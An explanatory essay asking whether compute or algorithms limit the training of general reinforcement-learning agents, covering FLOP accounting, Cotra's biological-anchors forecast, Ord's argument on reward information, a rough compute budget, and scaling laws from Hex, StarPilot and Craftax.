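# Is compute or are algorithms the limit on training general reinforcement-learning agents?

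## What is a general reinforcement-learning agent, and what would make compute its limit?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains software by trial and error. A system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned more of it. Researchers have used RL to build programs that mastered Go and the video game StarCraft II, to control robots and, more recently, to teach language models to solve mathematical problems and write code. Some forecasters think the same method could produce a single agent that handles images, language, physical control and the sciences, and that researchers lack the hardware to build it, not the ideas. Judging that claim requires knowing where RL uses computing power and what would make computing power the limit.

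### The loop

A game on a five-by-five board can show the parts of reinforcement learning. The agent, which is the program that learns, starts in the top left corner, and the exit is in the bottom right. The board and its rules are the environment. At each turn the agent receives an observation (the square it stands on) and picks an action (up, down, left or right). A move into a wall leaves it in place. The game stops after eight moves, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if it has reached the exit and 0 otherwise. One complete attempt is an episode, or rollout. The horizon, meaning the number of steps before the agent learns whether it succeeded, is eight.

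The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In current systems it is a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. The aim, as Murphy (2024) puts it in *Reinforcement Learning*, is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. A beginner's policy on the board gives each direction a probability of one quarter. After an episode, the simplest training rule goes back over the moves and, for each one, adjusts the network's parameters θ:

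θ ← θ + η · R · ∇ log π(a | o)

Here π(a | o) is the policy's probability of choosing action a given observation o, the gradient ∇ is the direction to change θ to raise this probability, R is the episode's reward, and η is a small step size. A win might raise the probability of "right" in the first square from 0.25 to 0.26. After a loss, θ stays the same because R = 0.

That last detail makes learning hard, because the agent learns nothing until its first win. To reach the exit in eight moves, a random player must move right four times and down four times, in any order. Only 70 of the 65,536 possible sequences do this, or about one episode in 936. On a ten-by-ten board with eighteen moves, the odds are one in 1.4 million.

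*From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces grid games to the field's early years, when researchers used them as toy problems to check that algorithms converge. The paper also distinguishes the environment from the task. In the same maze, an agent's task can be to find the exit, patrol the corridors or avoid traps, and only the reward changes. A domain, such as chess or web browsing, is a family of tasks with the same kind of observations, actions and rules.

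The same loop applies to language models with little change. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) treat the prompt and the text so far as the observation, and the next token (a word or part of one) as the action. The reward comes from an automatic check of the finished text, such as a comparison with a known answer. An extended conversation can run past 10,000 actions, compared with 250 to 3,000 in the famous game-playing systems. Choosing tokens at random would never earn a reward over that many actions. Pretraining, the earlier stage in which the model learns to predict large amounts of human text, makes rewards attainable because it makes sensible answers likely.

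Clay and colleagues tested how much this matters by rewarding models only for producing one exact film quotation. A model that started with about a 3.5% chance of producing it made no progress for 40 training steps and then learned it. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned it.

### What the compute pays for

The unit of computing work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives the usual rule of thumb that running a network once takes about two FLOP per parameter, and learning from the same input takes about four more for a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change. A network of N parameters therefore needs about 2N FLOP to choose an action and about 6N in total to learn from it.

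Pretraining uses only the 6N for learning, because people have already written the text. RL also uses 2N for acting, because its data does not exist until the agent acts. If the policy for the grid game has 1,000 parameters, an eight-move episode takes 16,000 FLOP to play and 48,000 to learn from. Playing until the first win takes about 15 million FLOP on the small board and 50 billion on the larger one. A modern chip can easily handle either, but doubling the side of the board multiplies the compute by about 3,400.

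Evaluating rewards is a third use of compute. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) splits the total into generating episodes, updating the policy and evaluating rewards. A rule that compares answers uses almost no compute, but a second neural network that grades each step of the reasoning uses a noticeable share of the total. In the paper's experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model, the best runs with rule-based rewards used about 72% of their FLOP on updates, and those with a grading network used about 44%.

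FLOP counts can mislead about energy and time, however. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured the energy used to develop Olmo 3, a family of open language models. For the larger reasoning model, generating episodes took 87% of the energy of the final training stages and about eight times as long as the matching updates, even though the rule of thumb implies that playing takes less compute than updating. A model writes tokens one after another, whereas an update can process a finished text all at once, so the same chips do far less arithmetic per second while writing. The episodes were also long, at more than 10,000 tokens on average.

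This double cost gives rise to two kinds of efficiency. A method is sample-efficient if it needs little experience to reach a given performance, and compute-efficient if it needs few FLOP. They come apart when an agent stores its experience and trains on it repeatedly. Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, studied this on simulated control tasks. They varied σ, the number of updates per step of experience, and found that the experience D needed to reach a fixed score follows

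D(σ) ≈ D_min + (β/σ)^α

where D_min, β and α are constants fitted to the task. More reuse means less experience, down to a floor that no amount of reuse removes. To put invented numbers on it, let the floor be 30,000 moves, β 70,000 and α 1. With one update per move the agent needs 100,000 moves and 100,000 updates. With eight it needs only 38,750 moves but 310,000 updates. At a fixed batch size, it has saved three fifths of the experience and tripled the cost of learning.

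Which of the two is better depends on how hard it is to collect experience. Rybkin and colleagues write the budget as C + δD, where C is compute, D is the amount of experience, and δ converts experience into units of compute. δ is close to zero for a grid game and large for a robot arm that wears out. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) could generate experience easily in a simulator, and they said they were optimising for compute. Their record score in Craftax, a game of exploration and combat, used 135 billion frames of play, compared with 4 billion for the previous record.

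In this literature, "sample" can mean a question or an episode. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with either 5 or 64 attempts, or episodes, at each mathematics question. They call the 64-attempt version more sample-efficient because it learned more from each question, but the 5-attempt version reached similar accuracy with much less compute. Which version is more efficient therefore depends on whether questions or episodes are scarce.

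### Three meanings of "general agent"

Researchers use the phrase, or something close to it, for quite different objects.

A general reinforcement-learning agent is one trained model that acts competently in many domains. Dreamer, the subject of *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), is instead a general algorithm, meaning that it works on many tasks but starts afresh on each. It learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings, which spared engineers a lot of tuning. But it trained a separate network for each task, so a network that had learned Minecraft had learned nothing about the others. The paper lists a single model across domains as future work.

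The phrase can also mean a single network that learns many tasks from scratch. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a suite of 200 tasks in 10 domains, from robot manipulation to arcade games. That range is broad for the field but narrow by the forecasters' standards, since every task involves continuous control and none involves the sciences. Even a narrower range is hard to learn from little experience. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) reports that no earlier system had trained one network from scratch on a standard set of 26 Atari games with the small amount of play allowed.

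A general agent can also be a pretrained model that gets further RL on many tasks, which is how developers now build language-model agents. In Olmo 3, a modest example, RL raised the same model's scores on following instructions by 8 to 13 points and on complex reasoning by 5 to 6 points.

Whether compute or algorithms are the limit may differ among these kinds of agent. With a separate network per task, the total compute is roughly the sum of what each task needs, and failure on one task doesn't affect the others. A single network trained from scratch has to find its first rewards in every domain by luck or clever exploration, and training on one task may damage its performance on another. For a pretrained model, learning from human text replaces much of the exploration it would otherwise need. Its RL stage may then stall because it lacks something that neither more compute nor a better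 update rule would provide. Results on Atari are therefore weak evidence about language models, and vice versa.

### A test for the limit

An input is the binding constraint if more of it would improve the result most while the other inputs stay fixed. This suggests a test for compute and algorithms. A researcher could measure the gain from using ten times the compute with the same algorithm, then the gain from using a better algorithm with the original compute. The input that produced the larger gain was the binding constraint.

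On the ten-by-ten board, with enough compute for 100,000 episodes, an agent that moves at random until its first win has about a 7% chance of ever seeing a reward. Ten times the compute raises that to 51%. With the original compute, an agent that remembers where it has been and walks each time to the nearest unvisited square is certain to find the exit within 99 episodes, because every episode uncovers at least one new square and only 99 are unknown at the start. The random agent would need about 6.5 million episodes for a 99% chance of finding it, or about 65,000 times as much compute, so the algorithm was the limit here.

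Compute can become the limit instead. Suppose the improved agent must find an exit that could be anywhere on a board of a billion squares, and each episode allows enough moves to cross the board. A cleverer search won't help much, but ten times the compute lets the agent search ten times as many squares.

This test specifies ten times the compute but not how much better the algorithm must be, so anyone can favor algorithms by imagining a good enough one. A fair comparison uses only existing methods and re-tunes the old one for the larger compute budget, since otherwise it could understate what compute can do.

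For the first half of the test, Zheng and colleagues used a single 2016 algorithm, re-tuned its settings at each scale, and fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts performance from compute. In Craftax, each tenfold increase in compute added about 224 points on the Elo scale used in chess. With that lead, the agent with more compute should outscore the other in nearly four games out of five. Their largest run fell about 80 points short of the scaling law's prediction. They did not compare algorithms, so their result shows that compute helps but not whether it was the limit.

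Bansal and colleagues came closer to a full comparison, though they compared compute with data rather than with algorithms. They pretrained a model of 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens and measured how much RL then improved it on competition mathematics. Moving to 4 billion parameters, which quadruples pretraining compute by the six-FLOP rule, did not increase that improvement. Adding 10 billion tokens, mostly mathematics, to the small model's pretraining increased it a lot, while raising compute by only a fifth. So a lack of the right data limited the gain from RL. The bigger model still scored higher than the original small model both before and after RL, so the result also depends on whether one measures the gain from RL or the final score.

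Inputs other than compute can be the limit, including data and reward checks. When Clay and colleagues replaced an all-or-nothing reward with partial credit, RL could teach models behaviour that they had almost no chance of producing at the start. Environments may be even scarcer, because a chemistry laboratory can't be copied for free the way a grid game can.

Elapsed time is the input people most often confuse with compute. More chips can play more episodes in parallel, but the moves within each episode still have to happen in order. Reducing the experience an agent needs doesn't necessarily shorten training either. In *MATCHA* (2026), a study of agents that learn in groups, more updates per step of experience reduced the experience needed but lengthened training, and settings with fewer updates progressed slightly faster in elapsed time. Morrison and colleagues found that during the training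 of Olmo 3, the chips that performed the updates were idle about three quarters of the time, waiting for episodes to finish. Adding more of those chips would have increased the available compute without improving the model.

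## Why might training one agent for every field need more compute than exists?

The argument that compute is the limit starts from RL's successes in single domains such as Go. An agent that was equally good in every field would seem to need the same kind of training in every field, and the total could be enormous. In steps:

1. RL reaches superhuman skill in a single domain once it has enough compute.
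2. Each domain takes a lot of compute.
3. A general agent has to learn many domains, and many of them involve far longer tasks than a board game does.
4. The total is more than present hardware can supply.
5. The remedy is therefore more hardware.

The steps don't fully support the conclusion, because if the total compute needed is too large, an algorithm that needed less would help just as much as extra chips. The first step also generalises from successes such as Go. Go has exact rules, a clear winner and a simulator that takes very little compute to run, so success there doesn't guarantee that enough compute would produce a superhuman chemist.

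### Who holds which part of the argument

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computing power had beaten methods that rely on human knowledge by a large margin. Sutton, a pioneer of RL, explained this by the falling price of computation. Researchers tend to work as if they will always have the computer they have now, and on a fixed computer, building in expert knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. But far more computing power becomes available in little more time than a typical research project takes, and the built-in knowledge then stops helping and can even get in the way.

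In Sutton's first example, chess, the program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. Go followed the same course 20 years later, though learning from self-play was also important. In speech recognition, statistical methods won a competition in the 1970s against programs that encoded facts about words, sounds and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks displaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

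These cases show that a good method can achieve a lot with enough compute, but each covers a single domain, and the chess program hardly used learning. Sutton did not estimate how much compute a general agent would need, or claim that hardware alone had been enough. In speech recognition, Sutton wrote, computation became available and "a means was found to put it to good use". Somebody had to find an algorithm that could use the extra compute, and Sutton named only two kinds that seem to scale without limit, search and learning.

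In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a thread of comments and estimates on the forum LessWrong, Nesov makes a more specific version of this argument about today's language models. He argues that pretraining gives a model shallow ability in almost everything, while RL gives it deep ability in particular skills. Developers still choose those skills by hand, so the deep abilities are patchy. Until the next level of compute arrives, which Nesov expects in about 2029–2031, he thinks pretraining alone won't produce a fully general AI, so some general form of RL would have to.

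Nesov lists RL on next-word prediction among the things developers could attempt once that compute arrives. The model would read ordinary text, write out its reasoning before guessing the next word, and earn a reward if the guess was right, so any web page could serve as training material. Morris (2025) proposed the same idea in *How to scale RL to 10^26 FLOPs* as an alternative to the messy work of building many environments at once.

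Suppose, as an invented example, that the model writes 100 tokens of reasoning before each guess and makes 16 attempts. It then writes 1,600 tokens for every token of text it learns from. Writing a token and learning from it takes about 8 FLOP per parameter, compared with 6 in pretraining, so each token of text takes about 2,100 times as much compute. A model with 100 billion parameters would need 6×10^24 FLOP to pretrain on 10 trillion tokens, and about 1.3×10^28 FLOP to go through the same text with RL.

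Another participant in the thread doubted that this would ever be worth the money. They argued that if the goal is to predict the next word, training a larger model the ordinary way should make better use of any given amount of compute, because it adjusts the network directly towards the right word, whereas RL has to learn from sampled guesses. Nesov answered that the aim is generality, since RL of this kind might bring deep ability to every subject people write about. Only experiments can settle this, and small ones can be run before 2029. NVIDIA's *RLP* describes a method that makes RL part of pretraining, and its benchmarks include a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

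Nesov doesn't treat compute as the only way forward, either. Elsewhere in the thread, Nesov considers a breakthrough in continual learning (a model that goes on learning while in use) the more likely route to rapid AI self-improvement, and estimates that it would need no more than the compute of 2026.

### Why longer tasks should cost more

An older forecast explains how long tasks could push up the bill. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated what it would take to train a single "transformative" model, one that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, with the algorithms of 2020. For models that learn the way current neural networks do, Cotra used this formula:

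training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the compute the model uses per subjective second, the amount of experience a person gets through in one second. H is the effective horizon, the number of subjective seconds it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. The last term is the number of horizons the training needs, which grows with the parameter count P. K and α are constants.

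Cotra estimated the compute needed to train a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. People take hours to learn a game, so the horizon length H is one hour, or 3,600 seconds. With 3 billion parameters, K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, training needs about 65 billion horizons. At 10^11 FLOP per subjective second, the total is about 2×10^25 FLOP, which Cotra priced at $200 million.

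A transformative model would be much larger. Cotra's central figures were 10^16 FLOP per subjective second and 3×10^14 parameters. With a horizon of one second, the formula gives about 6×10^30 FLOP. With a horizon of one year it gives 2×10^38, and nothing else has changed. Epoch AI summarises the forecast in three bands:

| Effective horizon | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight Cotra gave it |
|---|---|---|
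| 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| 17 minutes to 12 days | 3×10^34 | 30% |
| 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |

The remaining weight went to other estimation methods, such as counting all the computation that nervous systems performed during evolution. For comparison, the largest known training run on Epoch AI's list in 2026 was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. Even the shortest band is centred on 200,000 times that amount.

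Cotra considered such long horizons because machines learn slowly. Professional players of StarCraft II or Dota 2 train for a few years, whereas DeepMind's AlphaStar had 400,000 subjective years of StarCraft II and OpenAI Five had 7,000 of Dota 2. Cotra doubted that researchers could write a training rule by hand that learned as efficiently as a person, and expected them to train a model to become an efficient learner instead. Evolution did something similar with animals, whose generations last months or years, and it might take about that long to tell which of two models learns better.

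But the effective horizon can be much shorter than the task. A Dota match takes about 20 minutes by Cotra's reckoning, yet OpenAI Five became very strong with a horizon of about two minutes, largely because its skill in fast combat made up for mediocre long-term strategy. People can also reward sensible intermediate steps, so that a model gets feedback long before the final result. And a long decision may consist of many short pieces of reasoning that a model can learn separately. Cotra found every horizon from one second to several years plausible, and called this the biggest source of uncertainty.

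Later experiments lent some support to the form of the formula, but they didn't show which horizon to use. According to *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws*, the compute that RL needs grew as a power of model size. The exponent was similar to the one for other kinds of training, but the multiplier varied a lot between environments.

The forecast put the arrival of transformative AI around 2050, which now looks too late. It treated compute as the bottleneck, and it came close on spending and chip prices. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, attributes most of the forecast's error to algorithms. Cotra assumed they would become about 30% more efficient each year, but the review puts the true figure at about 200%, a tripling. Compute for the largest training runs grew about 3.6-fold a year over the same period.

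The review also reconsiders the horizons and favours intermediate ones. It rules out the shortest because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and many that take hours, without having transformed the world. Horizons of years look unnecessary because people can split most long projects into shorter pieces. The review finds that the choice of horizon affects the forecast date less than the speed of algorithmic progress does.

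### How little a pass/fail reward tells the agent

Another reason to expect RL to need a lot of compute is how little an agent can learn from each attempt. The philosopher Toby Ord makes this argument in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025).

Information theory measures information in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. If an agent succeeds with probability p, learning whether it passed or failed conveys on average at most

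H(p) = −p log2 p − (1−p) log2(1−p)

bits. At p = 0.5 this is exactly 1 bit. At p = 0.1 it is 0.47, and at p = 0.01 it is about 0.08, because an agent that nearly always fails learns little from failing again. The random player on the five-by-five board, who wins one episode in 936, gets about 0.012 bits per episode. The formula is symmetric, so an agent that succeeds 99% of the time also gets only 0.08 bits. That is awkward for developers who want to make a fairly good agent highly reliable.

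The formula does not include the length of the episode. The reward carries at most one bit of information, whether the model writes ten tokens or ten million before receiving it.

During pretraining, a model can learn from every token because it sees the correct answer after each prediction. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so each token can provide at most that much information. This falls to about 11 bits once the model knows which tokens are common, and Ord estimates that it is about 3 bits for most of the training, when the model can also use context to predict most tokens fairly well.

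Ord based the length of RL episodes on models from 2025. The first version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, wrote about 12,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition, and an updated version wrote about 23,000. At 10,000 tokens per episode, a pass/fail reward gives at most 0.0001 bits per token. Ord guessed that OpenAI's o3 model needed about a million output tokens for software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, so the reward for those tasks gives at most 0.000001 bits per token.

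Dividing 3 bits by these figures gives ratios of 30,000 and 3 million. Ord gives a range of 1,000 to 1,000,000, and the lower end would fit episodes of a few hundred tokens. The ratio is slightly higher per FLOP than per token, and it grows as tasks get longer. The evaluation group METR had found that the length of tasks AI models could complete was doubling every seven months.

These figures are upper limits, and a model may learn much less from a page of text. As a check, Ord made a rough estimate that GPT-4 had about 3 bits of storage in its parameters for every token of training text. This shows that the network had room for the information, but not that it used that room. Still, a model would have to miss nearly all the information available in pretraining to learn only a millionth of a bit per token.

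A more serious problem with the information argument is that some bits are more useful than others. Much of the information in web text is useless, such as the exact wording of a forum comment, while knowing whether an agent has completed its task is nearly always useful. Suppose a pretrained model already knows 1,000 ways to approach a problem and one of them works. Identifying that one takes only about 10 bits, but those bits could determine whether the model succeeds. A network that starts with random parameters has to learn far more. Because the argument doesn't establish how much skill a given number of bits produces, it can't be used to calculate how much compute a particular ability requires.

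Developers can also add signal by rewarding partial success. Clay and colleagues found that this can teach behaviour that an all-or-nothing reward can't. A reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits. Spread over a million tokens, that would still be about 90,000 times less information per token than pretraining provides, and Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from such a score. Rewarding each of a thousand intermediate steps would provide more signal, if someone could write reliable checks for all of them.

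RL has worked very well on language models, but Ord argues that its gains are deep but narrow. A model that practises competition mathematics gets very good at competition mathematics, whereas pretraining teaches thousands of things the developers never had in mind, from fashion advice to the politics of the Ming dynasty. GPT-3 and GPT-4 had abilities that surprised the people who released them, and Ord expects fewer such surprises as RL takes up a larger part of training. He cites DeepMind's Atari research as a precedent, where training on one game usually made the agent worse at others.

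If that is right, the low information content of rewards matters much more for a general agent than for a specialist. Developers would have to train the agent separately in each new field, because they could not count on skills from other fields carrying over. But this is Ord's hypothesis, and it does not follow from the formula.

### A budget for a general agent

None of these arguments gives a total for an agent built with current methods. A rough budget can, as long as its inputs are clearly guesses. Suppose the agent must learn 1,000 domains, with 10,000 tasks in each, and makes 100 attempts at every task. Each attempt takes 100,000 tokens:

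1,000 × 10,000 × 100 × 100,000 = 10^14 tokens

Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the cost depends on these active parameters. Let the model have 10^11 of them. At 8 FLOP per parameter for each token, the total is

10^14 × 10^11 × 8 = 8×10^25 FLOP

This total is about a sixth of the compute used to train Grok 4, so training on a thousand domains would not need more compute than exists. If each attempt took 10 million tokens, though, the total would rise to 8×10^27 FLOP, or 16 times what Grok 4 used.

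Grok 4 is now a low benchmark for training compute, because developers no longer publish the figures for most of their leading models. Nesov estimates that the largest models of 2026 took about 10^27 FLOP, and that OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, could train a model with about 4×10^27 FLOP. The smaller budget is 2% of that Abilene figure, and the larger budget is twice the Abilene figure.

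These comparisons understate how much chip time RL needs, because chips run less efficiently during RL than during pretraining. Utilisation is the share of a chip's maximum speed that a job reaches. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes utilisation of 15–35% for pretraining. For RL, it assumes 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. At the geometric midpoints of these ranges, a FLOP of RL takes 2.3 times as much chip time as a FLOP of pretraining by the main text's figures, and 7.2 times as much by the appendix's.

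After this correction, the smaller budget uses as many chips as a pretraining run of about 2×10^26 to 6×10^26 FLOP. That is still in the range of Grok 4's training compute and well within Abilene's capacity. The larger budget corresponds to about 2×10^28 to 6×10^28 FLOP, or 5 to 15 times what Abilene could do in one run.

Nesov reaches a similar result in a separate calculation, which estimates that a gigawatt of computing capacity costs about $12 billion a year and that a large model's output costs about $10 per million tokens to produce. Three months on one gigawatt would then yield 3×10^14 tokens. At that rate, the smaller budget would take one month and cost $1 billion, and the larger one would take more than eight years and cost $100 billion. These figures cover only generating the tokens, so the updates would add to them.

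Whether the larger budget needs "more compute than exists" depends on whether we count all the world's compute or only what one company could use for a training run. All the world's AI chips together could supply the larger budget much sooner than a single gigawatt site could. But no company has access to all of them or could spare most of its own for one training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, including what it used to serve customers.

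The final training run is also only part of what a developer pays for. Epoch AI found that final runs made up about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. The share was about 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. If a general agent followed the same pattern, the whole project would cost four to ten times as much as its final run. That could put even the smaller budget out of reach for all but the richest companies.

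### Which inputs decide the answer

Every input in the budget multiplies the others, so a tenfold change in any of them changes the total tenfold. The ones that matter most are therefore the ones with the widest range of plausible values. This table changes the inputs while leaving the rest at their starting values, before any correction for utilisation:

| Change to the starting budget | Total FLOP | Compared with Grok 4 |
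|---|---|---|
| None | 8×10^25 | 0.16 times |
| 16 attempts per task, not 100 | 1.3×10^25 | 0.03 times |
| 10^12 active parameters, not 10^11 | 8×10^26 | 1.6 times |
| 10 million tokens per attempt, not 100,000 | 8×10^27 | 16 times |
| Larger model and longer attempts | 8×10^28 | 160 times |

Episode length varies far more than the other inputs. The reasoning episodes of 2025 ran to about 10,000 tokens, a 90-minute software task may take a million, and a project lasting weeks could take far more. If the other inputs stay at their starting values, the compute needed matches Grok 4's training run at 625,000 tokens per episode and Abilene's capacity at 5 million. So by Ord's guess, training on 90-minute tasks in a thousand domains would take more compute than Grok 4 did, but a developer could still do it in 2026.

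A larger model reaches those thresholds with fewer tokens per attempt. Nesov puts the leading models of 2026 at about 10^12 active parameters, ten times the starting value. For a model that large, the budget matches Grok 4 at 62,500 tokens per attempt and reaches Abilene's limit at 500,000. Training it on 90-minute tasks would take more compute than Abilene can supply. The largest budget in the table is about 40% of the 2×10^29 FLOP that Nesov expects a single model to use in 2031. Correcting for utilisation raises it to about one to three such runs. If both the inputs and Nesov's projection are right, the hardware of the early 2030s might be roughly enough to train a very large model on very long tasks in a thousand fields.

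The rule of thumb of 8 FLOP also underestimates the compute needed for long episodes, because it leaves out the arithmetic a language model does to use earlier text. That arithmetic grows as the text gets longer. An agent can avoid some of it by summarising its work and continuing from the summary alone, but it may then lose details it needs later.

The number of attempts needed is harder to estimate. A hundred attempts at a task yield at most 100 bits from pass/fail rewards, and about 8 bits if the agent succeeds 1% of the time. The whole budget allows a billion attempts and so at most a billion bits, compared with about 30 trillion from pretraining on 10 trillion tokens. Making each attempt 100 times longer multiplies the training compute by 100 without raising the billion-bit limit. Nobody knows whether a billion bits would be enough for a thousand fields. It could be far too few if Ord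 is right, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, that RL training compute must rise 10,000-fold to match the gain from using 100 times more compute when the model answers.

The number of domains is partly a matter of definition, since all of software engineering could count as one domain or as fifty. The compute needed depends instead on how many tasks the agent has to practise, which would fall if learning in one field helped with the next. For instance, if practice in a few hundred fields were enough for the agent to handle the rest, the total compute would drop several-fold. It would rise if the fields interfered with one another.

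Epoch AI reports that training compute grows fivefold a year. At that rate, a sixteenfold gap would close in under two years. But according to *Slowdown After 2028*, funding can't sustain this pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has become an enormous commercial success by then.

When tasks are short, developers may run out of good ones before they run out of chips, and more hardware would not supply more tasks. The budget requires 10 million tasks, each with an automatic check for success. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes leading developers' main bet as training on millions of verifiable tasks across thousands of environments. Nesov calculates that the compute of 2026–2027 could cover about a billion tasks, with 16 attempts of 20,000 tokens at each, but doubts that developers have nearly that many different tasks. Epoch AI warns that without diverse, high-quality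 environments, much of any extra RL compute could be wasted.

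## Do agents that learn from scratch improve through more compute or better algorithms?

Compute and algorithms are easiest to compare in games, because a simulator can supply as much experience as an agent can use and score it automatically. Agents that start from random parameters also get all their skill from RL, since they learn nothing from human text. These agents have improved steadily with compute in several games, but in others a bigger network made the agent worse until researchers redesigned the network. Better algorithms have cut the amount of play needed to learn Atari games about 500-fold.

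### Board games

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) trained about 200 agents to play Hex, in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. The agents used AlphaZero, a DeepMind algorithm that learns by playing against itself and searches through possible moves. Jones chose Hex because a larger board makes the game harder without changing its rules.

Each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points, until the agent played perfectly. An agent with twice its opponent's training compute won about two games in three. These figures were the same for every board from 3×3 to 9×9, but the compute needed for perfect play rose sevenfold with each extra row and column.

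By Jones's formula, perfect play on the 9×9 board takes about 1.6×10^16 FLOP, and a single consumer graphics card trained an agent to that level in under three hours. If the formula held up to 19×19, the size of a Go board, perfect play would take about 4×10^24 FLOP, just under 1% of Grok 4's training compute. Jones did not test boards that large, but formulas fitted to the smaller boards in the study predicted the results on the larger ones. Neumann and Gros later found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago, according to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024).

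These games suit RL unusually well. Their rules are exact, so AlphaZero can look ahead reliably, and self-play always provides an equally strong opponent. The agent therefore wins about half the time, so each result provides close to one bit of information.

### Why raw scores hid the pattern

Single-player games have no opponent to measure against, and their scores can rise unevenly. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) gives the example of StarPilot, a shooting game that awards 1 point for each enemy destroyed and 10 for finishing the level. An agent has to learn to aim and dodge before it can average 5 or 10 points, but then needs little extra skill to reach 15 or 20. A graph of score against compute therefore has bends that come from the scoring rules, and a formula that fits one part of the curve can fail on the next.

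Hilton and colleagues replaced the score with "intrinsic performance", the least compute that any model in a family needs to reach the same score. Suppose a medium-sized network can average 10 points after 10^15 FLOP of training, and no other network in the family can do it with less. Every agent that averages 10 points then has an intrinsic performance of 10^15 FLOP, even a huge network that took 10^17 FLOP to reach that score.

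With this measure, one formula fitted three arcade-style games, a one-on-one version of Dota 2 and a toy task of labelling handwritten digits:

I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^(α_N) + (E_c/E)^(α_E)

I is intrinsic performance, N is the number of parameters and E is the amount of experience. The other letters are constants fitted to each game. The first term on the right is the handicap from too small a network, and the second is the handicap from too little experience.

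A larger network can learn from less experience, but it would still need far more than a person does. In StarPilot, the formula implies that an infinitely large network would need about half as much experience to match the largest one Hilton and colleagues trained. It would still take about 18 million steps to reach a score that a person reaches after a few attempts at a slowed-down version, which is roughly 10,000 times as much experience as the person needs. Hilton and colleagues point out that this comparison is unfair, since people can already recognise objects on a screen. For Dota 2, where the agent receives structured data instead of images, they roughly estimate that the gap is 100 to 1,000 times. If the formula is right, a larger network alone could not have closed either gap, and the agents also needed prior knowledge or a better way to learn.

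The researchers also used the digit task to test whether long horizons increase the amount of training needed. They lengthened the horizon from 1 step to 256 by changing how far back the training rule spread the credit for each reward. The experience needed for 99% accuracy rose roughly linearly with the horizon, much as Cotra's formula assumes. But each digit was independent of the last, so the task required no exploration or planning, and real tasks with long horizons may be harder.

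Intrinsic performance measures skill in units of compute, so it can't show how much an agent would improve with more compute. Forecasting that improvement requires a separate measure of skill.

### Craftax with more compute

Zheng and colleagues compared agents by turning single-player games into contests. They set aside 1,024 versions of each game and ran every agent on all of them. In each version, the agent with the higher score beat the other. They used these results to calculate Elo ratings, with a random player at zero. The size of a win doesn't affect the ratings, so uneven scoring rules distort them much less.

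The researchers used A2C, a 2016 algorithm that trains a network both to choose actions and to estimate the reward still to come. It reinforces actions that lead to more reward than estimated. They ran it on Starpilot and Craftax with compute budgets from 10^14 to 10^19 FLOP. At budgets up to 10^17 FLOP, they tried 49 combinations of learning rate and batch size for each of four network sizes and used the results to predict good settings for larger runs.

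Craftax is the harder game. To win, a player must gather resources, craft tools and fight through nine floors of increasingly dangerous enemies. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025) describes the game as a test of reasoning over many thousands of steps. According to *CODE-SHARP* (2026), it is difficult even for expert human players, and no trained agent was known to have got past the first four levels.

For Craftax, Zheng and colleagues obtained this scaling law:

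Elo = 223.86 · log10 C − 1987

C is the training compute in FLOP. The law gives a rating of 1,819 at 10^17 FLOP, 2,042 at 10^18 and 2,266 at 10^19. Ten times the compute adds 224 points, and a lead of that size means a win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−224/400)), or 78%.

The law was fitted to runs of up to 10^17 FLOP, so the larger runs tested its predictions. The best agents at 10^18 FLOP did slightly better than predicted, with a rating of 2,088. At 10^19 FLOP the rating was 2,186, only 98 points higher, which corresponds to a 64% win rate against the 10^18 agents. In Starpilot, the last tenfold increase in compute added 202 points instead of the predicted 241.

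The gains from compute may be starting to shrink in Craftax, but one data point isn't enough to tell. The experiments covered several network sizes at a compute budget of 10^18 but only one at 10^19, so the largest run may have had worse settings.

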